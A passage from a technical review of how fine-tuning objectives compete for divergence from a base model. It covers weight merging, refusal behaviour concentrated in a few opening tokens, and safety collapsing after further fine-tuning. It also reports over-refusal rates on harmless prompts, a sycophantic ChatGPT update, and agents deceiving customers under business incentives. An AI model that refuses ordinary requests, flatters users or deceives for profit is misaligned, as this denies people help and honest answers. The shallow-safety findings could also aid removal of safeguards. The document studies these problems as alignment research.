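One of the models being averaged can be the base model itself. Shi and colleagues group Lin and colleagues' work on reducing the alignment tax together with rewarded soups, as forms of parameter merging. Under the product rule, mixing a single specialist equally with its base has the same effect as doubling β. A specialist that gained 4 at 8 nats from the base becomes a model that gains 2 at 2 nats, which is half the gain at a quarter of the distance. Ideal training with the higher β would have produced the same model, but mixing lets the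 developer choose the distance after training.

Averaging can improve the reward per nat when several runs share an objective. Suppose two runs each use 8 nats on the same reward and another 2 on drift in unrelated directions. Their equal-weight product keeps the full gain and reduces the drift from 2 nats to 1, for a total of 9 nats instead of 10. Specialists for different objectives don't get this benefit, because averaging shrinks their useful movement along with their drift.

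### When weight changes have opposite signs

Two specialist models may change the same weight in opposite directions. If helpfulness training raises a weight by 0.4 and harmlessness training lowers it by 0.4, averaging returns the weight to its original value, and the merged model may lose part of what each specialist learned. Averaging also dilutes important changes with small incidental ones. If three specialists change a weight by +0.4, −0.1 and −0.03, the average change is only +0.09.

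Trimming methods are meant to prevent this. They first reset each specialist's smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that these matter little. Then, for each weight, they average only the changes whose sign has the larger total. In the example, trimming removes the −0.03. The remaining changes total 0.4 in the positive direction and 0.1 in the negative direction, so the merged change is +0.4.

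This keeps more of the first specialist's change but discards the second's change of −0.1, which may have been important to its objective. Trimming can also use more of the divergence budget than plain averaging, because it keeps the surviving changes at full size. Part of any improvement may therefore come from moving further from the base model, which the developer could also do by scaling up a plain average.

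Opposite signs do not prove that the objectives conflict. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attention layer, the part of a network that decides which earlier tokens to use. The layer multiplies two weight matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the original layer with the reversed one sets both matrices to zero. Two models that behave identically can therefore produce a broken average, although this extreme case is unlikely when the models share a starting point.

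### Trade-offs that averaging misses

No weighted average of the specialist models' parameters may match the optimum for a given set of reward weights, even if the specialists share a starting point and are perfectly trained. Shi and colleagues proved this for KL-penalised training, and Agnihotri and colleagues restate the proof when arguing that merging methods fail to reach Pareto optimality.

The counterexample has three possible responses, which the base model gives equally often. Reward 1 is one point for the first response and zero for the others, and rewards 2 and 3 do the same for the second and third responses. With β = 1 and reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy's output scores must be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, give or take a constant added to all three. (The network exponentiates its scores and normalises them to get probabilities.)

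The specialists are tiny two-layer networks. Averaging multiplies specialist i's contribution to each layer by its coefficient λᵢ, and the layers multiply together, so the merged scores are λ1², λ2² and λ3². To match the best policy, the coefficients would have to sum to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) = 1.39. They must sum to one, so no average can match it. The probability product matches it because it combines the scores directly.

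The loss in this example is small. Setting the merging coefficients equal to the reward weights gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with the ideal 23%, 32% and 45%. By the earlier formula for distance from the tilted policy, the merged model falls short on the training objective by about 0.005 points, or 13% of the possible improvement over the base model. Letting the coefficients sum to 1.39 would remove the shortfall, so a plain average again does not move far enough from the base model.

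The merged model is also Pareto-optimal for the three KL-penalised objectives, because it is the exact optimum for reward weights of about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59. The counterexample therefore shows that averaging misses part of the frontier and that the merging coefficients are not the true reward weights. It does not show that some other model beats merged models on every objective. Agnihotri and colleagues left rewarded soups out of their language model experiments, reasoning that RiC, one of their baselines, already outperforms it.

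A more serious failure occurs when the specialists are trained without a KL penalty. Suppose there are four responses and two rewards. The first response scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the second does the reverse. One of the remaining two responses scores ½ on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, one specialist always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. The specialists are the same whether the third or the fourth response is the good compromise, so Shi and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the specialists can reliably find it.

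With a KL penalty, each specialist still gives the compromise some probability, which indicates how well the compromise scores on that specialist's objective. A developer who plans to merge models therefore has a reason to keep the penalty, even if the reward is safe to optimise without one. In practice, stopping training early may preserve some of this information without a penalty.

### A failed interpolation

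Averaging can also fail badly. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated running robot, using two scripted teachers, one favouring speed and the other calm, energy-efficient movement. They trained a control policy for each teacher from the same initialisation, then averaged the two policies' weights. The table shows how each mixture scored with both teachers.

| Share of the second policy | Return for the first teacher | Return for the second teacher |
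|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The equal mixture scored about two-thirds lower than the 20% mixture with both teachers. Conflict between the teachers does not explain the drop, because a trade-off would have raised one score while lowering the other. The more likely cause is that the two sets of weights were incompatible, which would be a form of interference.

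Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only when the models stay in a connected region of weight space, where every point on the line between them also performs well. Sharing an initialisation did not ensure this. Rame and colleagues had already warned that networks trained from scratch lack this property, and they reported that averaging succeeded on locomotion tasks when the policies started from the same pretrained weights. The failure is therefore weak evidence against merging language models that share extensive pretraining, but it could become relevant if fine-tuning moved their weights very far.

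Testing a few mixtures on each objective before deployment would reveal whether the specialists' weights are incompatible. If scores on every objective drop at intermediate coefficients, changing the coefficients is unlikely to produce a good compromise. Multiplying the specialists' probabilities might still produce one, because it doesn't require compatible weights.

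## Where in a response the divergence is spent

A fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model is the sum of the divergences at each token of its responses, whether developers balance the objectives in one training run or merge specialist models afterwards. A total of 3 nats could come from tiny changes at 300 tokens or from one large change at the start. In safety training, much of the change is in the opening words of a refusal. Changes in length and style also account for some of the divergence, but that alone doesn't show that too little was left for another objective.

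### Paying where the outcome is decided

The filtered model described earlier always follows a rule at a cost of −ln p nats, where p is the base model's rate of compliance. It also determines where in a response that cost falls. At each position, it multiplies the base model's probability for a token by

P(compliance | text up to and including the token) / P(compliance | text before the token)

with both probabilities taken from the base model. Over a complete response, the logarithms of these ratios add up to −ln p. Tokens that settle whether the response will comply carry nearly all the divergence, and tokens that merely follow from them carry almost none.

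Suppose the base model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, but completes the refusal 95% of the time once it has written "I cannot". Always refusing requires 2.30 nats of divergence from the base model. In a response that opens with "I cannot", those two words account for ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.25 nats, and everything after them accounts for 0.05. The average over a 300-token response is 0.008 nats per token, which doesn't show that nearly all of the divergence is in the first two words.

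### A few words of refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Llama and Gemma chat models. The KL divergence between each chat model and its pretrained base model, measured on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote its own responses to these requests, 96.1% began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

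The researchers then gave the pretrained models the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the pretrained Llama-2-7B's ordinary responses harmful. With a refusal opening, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five openings they used. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its aim just by making the opening more likely.

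Teaching a model to open with a refusal requires little movement away from the base model. If a pretrained model opened 1% of its answers with a refusal, raising that to 96.1% and changing nothing else would take about 4.3 nats of divergence, all in the opening.

Neither standard training method pushes the model to diverge from the base model beyond the opening of a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, who don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own responses. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model almost never begins a harmful answer, so training has little chance to correct what follows such a beginning.

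### Why later tokens get little training

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. They measured it on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Two pretrained Llama models gave low probabilities to the first few tokens of both kinds of response and much higher probabilities, around 0.5, to later tokens.

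Supervised training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. This factor is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, later tokens contribute little to the gradient at the start of training if the base model is nearly certain of them.

The measured probabilities are well short of near-certainty, and at 0.5 the push is still about half as strong as at 0.01, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the concentration in real models. A related argument works better, because it averages the push over many training examples. The average push on a token's score is the difference between how often the token appears in the data and the probability the model gives it. If half the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist",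 and the base model already gives each 50%, the pushes cancel out. They can therefore cancel even when the base model is uncertain how a refusal continues, as long as its own refusals resemble those in the training data.

### Why the cheap solution is fragile

A safeguard that depends on the opening of a response gives little protection if the response starts differently, because safety training hardly changed the probabilities of the later tokens.

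Further fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also weaken the safety behavior at the start of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless dialogue summaries, its share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training but restrained divergence from the chat model, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly on the rest, the harmful share was 3.2% and the score for summary quality was 50.1 instead of 51.7. The restraint lowered performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The Gemma chat model stayed safe under ordinary training on the same data, so the problem is not equally severe in every model.

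These results suggest that measuring divergence by position could be useful. A uniform penalty restrains every token equally, but a developer who knows which tokens matter for safety can restrain those more tightly and leave the others freer to change.

### Shallow safety without a shortage of divergence

Qi and colleagues measured KL divergence along harmful answers that another model had written, and they describe the first few tokens as taking most of the KL "budget" for safety. Their graph does not quite show this, because a training penalty averages the divergence over the fine-tuned model's own responses, which are nearly all refusals. The two measurements are guaranteed to agree only at the first token, because no earlier text can differ there.

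The distinction affects how much divergence deeper safety requires. Suppose a chat model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and further training makes it turn back to a refusal each time, adding 20 nats of divergence to that response. Its average divergence rises by only 0.002 nats. A tight limit on divergence therefore can't explain why safety training leaves the later tokens unchanged. The better explanation is that the model so rarely gets that far into a harmful answer that neither the reward nor the penalty has much effect there.

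To make safety training affect later tokens, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal follows the first part of a harmful answer. The model's KL divergence from the pretrained model rose substantially on later tokens of harmful answers, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also included ordinary prompts with the chat model's original answers, which would have helped preserve helpfulness.

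### Length as a cheap feature

Making answers longer can take very little divergence. Suppose a base model stops after each sentence with a probability of 50%, so its answers average two sentences. Lowering the probability to 25% doubles the average to four sentences and adds 0.13 nats of divergence at each of the four decisions, or 0.52 nats in total. Nothing else in the answer has to change. The divergence is small because the base model's answers already vary a lot in length.

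Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how much of what a model learns is about the length of its responses. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss, and SLiC replaces it with a hinge loss. They ran each method with seven values of β to give different KL budgets, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

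The win rate rose and then fell as the budget increased, as it does with overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Most runs with loose budgets did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted them about as well.

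Rafailov and colleagues then tested how well a response's length predicted log(π/π_ref), whose average is the KL divergence. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, and in models of every size when the KL budget was smaller. They therefore hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features such as length when either its capacity or its KL budget is limited.

A second experiment fits this idea. Adding a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved its length-adjusted win rate. At small budgets, however, its unadjusted win rate was lower than the ordinary model's, probably because the ordinary model had won some comparisons through extra length. The correction did not prevent the decline at large budgets.

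### Does scarce divergence favour simple features?

At the exact optimum of ideal training, log(π/π_ref) equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. Changing β rescales this quantity without changing how well length predicts it, at least when length and reward are jointly normal. KL also depends on how much probabilities change, regardless of how complex the rule behind the changes is. A simple feature and a subtle one therefore add the same divergence if they vary equally among the base model's responses.

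Any preference for simple features must therefore come from how networks learn. A network may learn a rule about length first, because the same rule applies to every prompt, while accuracy requires different words each time. A tight limit on divergence could then stop the model before it learned much else, just as ending training early would.

R² measures the share of variation that length explains, not the size of length's effect. Suppose length accounts for 1 unit of variance out of 2 under a small budget, and 4 out of 16 under a large one. R² falls from 50% to 25%, but the effect of each extra word doubles. A larger budget can therefore produce a lower R² and a stronger preference for long answers.

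A direct test would compare the final model from a tightly constrained run with an early checkpoint from a loosely constrained run at the same KL. If the constraint itself favours length, the tightly constrained model should depend on length more. If both depend on it equally, the order of learning is enough to explain the pattern.

### Style in the training signal

Style also accounts for much of the token-by-token signal in a newer kind of safety training. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method in which a reasoning model, the student, learns from a copy of itself, the teacher. The teacher receives extra instructions to identify the harm in a request and refuse it. The student writes a response without those instructions, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

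About 8% of the tokens carried 80% of the KL between student and teacher. Liu and colleagues classified these high-KL tokens by comparing the two models' most likely choices. The safety-critical classes covered turns towards refusal (from "The" to "But"), shifts towards checking the request (from "make" to "check") and words about harm, such as "illegal". They made up 29.0% of the classified tokens and 48.3% of the KL, so a safety-critical token carried, on average, about 2.3 times as much KL as one of the others. The researchers attribute the rest largely to style. The remaining tokens include punctuation, small grammatical words, substitutions that don't affect the decision to refuse, and positions where both models preferred the same token with different confidence.

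Across whole responses during training, the safety tokens accounted for 7.3% of the KL. This is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, which implies about 39% (48.3% of 80%). The 7.3% is an average over training, during which the student adopted many of the teacher's safety choices, which may explain part of the gap. Both figures are shares of the student's distance from the teacher, not of the trained model's distance from its base.

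The KL at a token was a poor guide to the token's value for safety. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2% of the tokens, chosen in three ways.

| Tokens used for training | Safety | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80.36 | 61.33 |
| Largest KL | 85.27 | 61.63 |
| Chosen by meaning | 90.02 | 62.77 |

The labels are also imperfect, because training on tokens that look purely stylistic can still teach the model to refuse. Training only on grammatical words and punctuation, which Liu and colleagues class as irrelevant to safety, raised the model's safety score from 54.41 to 75.63. Training on the unrelated substitutions raised it to 79.12, slightly more than the 77.97 from the turns towards refusal, though it used about 20 times as many tokens. The refusal instructions affect the teacher's probabilities at all these positions, and every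 update changes weights that the whole response depends on.

### Confining the change to safety words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the training signal to 50 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The method adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations to create a teacher that refuses everything, then selects the tokens that this teacher most consistently favours compared with the original model. The student writes responses to 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares student and teacher on only those 50 tokens at every position.

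When the researchers selected tokens from only the first position of the teacher's refusals, they got openings such as "Sorry". Selecting from the first seven positions added words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which give the reason for refusing. When they used the original Llama 3 8B model's responses instead of the teacher's, paragraph breaks dominated the list. The student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the share of its responses that were harmful rose from 1% to 75% on one test.

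With the proper list, an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rate of harmful responses over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while its average score on five general tests rose from 68.90 to 69.17. The harmful-response rate fell less for two Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% and from 3.75% to 3.54%. In all four models tested, applying the loss to the whole vocabulary gave an average mathematics and coding score 0.4 to 3.9 points lower than SafeSteer did.

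SafeSteer confines the loss to the 50 tokens, but the divergence extends to the rest of the vocabulary because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probabilities of those tokens lowers the others. If the 50 tokens' combined probability at some position rises from 2% to 50%, the KL there is 1.27 nats even if the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

The loss itself also limits how far the student moves. For each selected token, the loss is p ln(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. It is lowest when p is q/e, or about 37% of q. When Li and colleagues removed this limit by rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one, the Qwen model's harmful rate fell further, to 0.21%, but its general score dropped to 66.13. Some of SafeSteer's success may therefore come from moving the student less, as well as from choosing the right words.

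### Spreading the change through the response

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to change a reasoning model's whole response. It uses reinforcement learning with four rewards: for checking a request for harmful intent, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. After training, the KL divergence from the original reasoning model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general tasks.

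A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while its average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82. If large divergence on safety prompts automatically reduced the divergence available for other tasks, the general scores should have fallen further. Sustained divergence adds up quickly over a long chain of reasoning. At 0.05 nats per token, a 2,000-token response would diverge from the original model by 100 nats, more than 20 times as much as the refusal opening in the earlier example.

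This is only weak evidence that deep changes are harmless, because SAVeR² also trains on general reasoning problems and uses gradient projection to protect performance on them. Some of the KL divergence may also reflect the format of the responses rather than better judgement about safety, because a preliminary stage taught the model a set sequence of assessing, identifying, justifying, refusing and redirecting.

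Helpfulness fell on prompts that the general tests don't cover. The version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.67% of harmless prompts in tests of excessive refusal, compared with 4.67% for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced the refusal rate to 22.33% but lowered the average on two safety tests from 98.99 to 96.05. The low KL on mathematics problems did not reveal the excessive refusals, since harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones are a different kind of prompt.

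### Testing whether another objective lost out

A large KL at a token shows that training changed the model there. An experiment that holds the total divergence fixed would be needed to show that the change limited progress on another objective. A developer could train for helpfulness twice to the same total KL, the second time with an added penalty on changes in length and style. If human judges, ignoring length and style, found the second model more helpful, then changes in length and style had used some of the first model's divergence that could have made it more helpful.

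By the earlier Gaussian formula, an independent style objective that used 0.5 of 8 nats would reduce the helpfulness gain by only 3%, while one that used 4 nats would reduce it by 29%. A feature that takes little divergence to change, such as length, can thus alter a model's answers noticeably while barely reducing the gains on other objectives.

The safety experiments did not hold total KL fixed in this way. In EOPSA, ignoring the stylistic tokens raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 86.11 to 91.15, but the training had no limit on distance from the original model, so there was no fixed budget of divergence to shift from style to safety. The improvement more likely came from removing updates that were diluting the safety signal.

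## Which objectives lose, and whether distance is the cause

Fine-tuning has made models less honest, less calibrated, worse at reasoning, less safe and quicker to refuse harmless requests. Competition for a limited divergence from the base model could explain why an objective improves less than it would if trained alone. But competition alone can't push an objective below its starting level, because keeping the base model's behaviour requires no divergence. Most of the documented losses are declines below that level, which require conflict, interference or a faulty reward.

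### Honesty

The best-known loss of honesty is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as that a mistaken calculation is correct. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no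 specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The Gaussian model shows how an added reward can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose agreement with the user has a correlation of −0.3 with the primary reward and +0.5 with the ratings, and the two rewards are independent and have equal variance. At 8 nats, training on the primary reward alone lowers agreement by 1.2 standard deviations, while adding the ratings with equal weight raises it by 0.57. At 32 nats the rise would be twice as large, so a bigger budget would make a model trained on this mixture more sycophantic. OpenAI's account gives no weights or divergences, but it points to a faulty reward with too much influence.

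*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the covariance formula to agreement with false claims. The change in sycophancy depends on how strongly the reward favours agreement and how often the base model already agrees. In the earlier example, one extra point of reward raised a response's probability from 10% to 23% at β = 1 and to 90% at β = 0.23. If a model agrees with a false claim only 0.1% of the time, the same extra point raises this to 0.27% at β = 1 and 7.5% at β = 0.23. Confidence in the facts therefore protects a model, but less so as optimisation gets stronger.

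Optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to bias in the human comparisons. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among those no more sycophantic than the base model. If the reward depends only on agreement, the remedy restores the base model.

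Making a model more honest than its base requires divergence, so honesty could lose when other objectives compete for the same limited distance. It can also lose because nothing rewards it. A reward that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else always favours guessing over admitting ignorance. *TruthRL* (2025) instead scores correct answers, admissions of uncertainty and false answers separately. If these score 1, 0 and −1, guessing has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In one of the paper's main results, false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

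Helpfulness rewards can also be poor measures of accuracy. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained only on helpfulness with models trained only on harmlessness. The harmlessness models did better on adversarial tests of helpfulness, including factuality and precise instruction following, which penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise. Some of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and honesty may therefore come from a helpfulness reward that overrates plausible answers.

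Honesty and business goals really conflict when the truth costs the model's operator money, for example when a company owes a customer a refund. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21% of cases before further training. The rate was 23–25% after training toward business goals and 17–18% after training toward honesty. The intervals around the honesty effects run from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of more than 10, so these results don't establish that honesty training reduced deception.

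### Calibration and diversity

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 3 percentage points. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the pretrained versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruction-tuned ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

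Even a perfect reward for accuracy can cause overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B a probability of 40%. If it samples its answer, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always choosing A raises this to 60% and moves the model 0.51 nats from where it started, but it then gives A a probability of 100%. Accuracy and calibration conflict because the same probabilities determine both the model's answer and its confidence. A model that expressed its confidence in words could satisfy both objectives.

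Diversity decreases for a similar reason. A reward that scores responses one at a time favours repeating the best response over alternating between several that are almost as good. The KL penalty preserves some variety, but less as β falls.

Hu and colleagues recovered part of the lost calibration by interpolating between the weights of the two versions. The table shows the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. IFEval measures instruction following, and a higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

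| Share of instruction-tuned weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 40% | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At 40%, the mixture is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the instruction-tuned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not zero-sum. This holds for accuracy and calibration on this test, but the mixture also loses almost half of the instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions.

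Mixtures also improved diversity. On NoveltyBench, which tests for varied and useful answers to open-ended prompts, some mixtures of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model combined variety and usefulness better than their parent models did. On SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people will respond to questions, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

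Safety was much more fragile than instruction following. Moving 10% of the way back towards the pretrained weights barely affected Gemma's instruction following but removed about two-thirds of its gain on ToxiGen. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same step lowered its ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. This contradicts the paper's statement that no mixture is less safe than the pretrained model. The test may be crude, since Gemma's score hardly moves from 43.2 until the mixture is more than halfway to the instruction-tuned weights.

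These results show that overconfidence grew as the model moved along this path through weight space. If calibration had suffered because the model diverged too little, moving further would have helped and moving back would not. Calibration, instruction following and safety also changed at different rates along the path, so a single distance can't describe what each objective loses. Hu and colleagues do not report KL, so the size of the divergence in nats is unknown.

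### Reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. Other researchers had built this model by training an instruction-tuned Qwen model to write out long chains of reasoning. One safety dataset paired harmful questions with a short, fixed passage of "thinking" followed by an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH problems.

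| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause.

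Other results from Huang and colleagues count against this. When they trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4%. Its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a gain in safety can't explain the lost accuracy. A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only 1 point on GPQA, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because SafeChain's responses came from a model related to it.

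*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of the training responses matters. Its method, OPSA, trains a model on its own fresh responses through the kind of self-distillation that EOPSA uses, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher gets extra instructions that encourage it to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. The researchers chose the refusal instructions by measuring how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. Instructions that did this more often also produced safer models after training.

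The main comparison was with ThinkSafe, which uses the same prompts but trains on a fixed set of responses the model generated in advance. The table shows average results across five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
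| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA produced the safest models and almost eliminated the average loss of reasoning ability, though the smallest model still lost 3.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.5 points, but only because its coding improved. Its GPQA score fell from 58.8% to 56.6%, and its two mathematics scores fell by less than a point.

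Interference explains most of this tax, since changing the training method removed most of the loss without making the models less safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, another remedy aimed at interference. During safety training, RPSA freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Fu and colleagues do not report how far each model moved from its original, so OPSA may have preserved reasoning partly by moving the models less on unrelated prompts, as on-policy training did in the earlier experiments on forgetting.

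### Helpfulness

Safety training can make a model refuse requests that only resemble harmful ones. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A model that can't tell the two apart has to either refuse or answer questions about both. Letting it diverge further from the base model would not supply the missing knowledge.

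The researchers mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. They sorted the safety data into prompts with only harmful content, only ill intent, or both. The benefit of adding ill-intent data levelled off at about 3,000 examples, while adding harmful-content data kept helping. They therefore chose 14,000 safety examples, mostly of harmful content, and combined them with a version of DPO that focuses on the most important parts of each response. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

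| Training | Safety on hard prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Modified DPO, 14,000 chosen examples | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The run with 60,000 examples was not on the Pareto frontier, since the smaller dataset gave better results on both measures. Because the method and the data changed together, the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Tan and colleagues call the last column helpfulness, but it averages tests such as MMLU and school mathematics. It therefore shows a loss of ability, which would be interference, and doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

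Fu and colleagues measured those refusals directly, and the results depended heavily on the prompts. After ThinkSafe training, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 27.0% of those in WildBenign, so testing only on XSTest would have missed most of the problem. OPSA was better on average but not for every model. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals on WildBenign from zero to 20.8%, while ThinkSafe raised them to 7.6%.

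Over-refusal itself uses divergence, so a shortage of divergence can't explain it. Across both sets of harmless prompts, OPSA raised that Qwen model's average refusal rate from 0.2% to 11.9%. If these were rates for sampled responses, the change would use at least 0.37 nats on such prompts, which the model could have avoided by answering as before. The more likely causes are interference, when refusals spread to requests that the model could recognise as harmless, and a faulty reward or dataset that doesn't penalise these refusals. The objectives still conflict on requests whose purpose is unclear.

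### Safety after later fine-tuning

A finished model can become less safe when another developer fine-tunes it. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on various datasets. A language model judge then scored the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. These are the scores after updating all the weights.

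| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on a hundred mathematics problems did most of the damage that openly harmful data did, but the same problems had little effect on Llama. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, Llama's score stayed at 1.10 after both harmless datasets, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is too strong.

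Springer and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which safety depends on a few directions in weight space where small movements have large effects. Training on mathematics may start at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the training loss can bend the path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The decline in safety grows with the square of that movement, and so at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it followed the fourth power exactly, doubling the length of a short run would make the decline 16 times as large.

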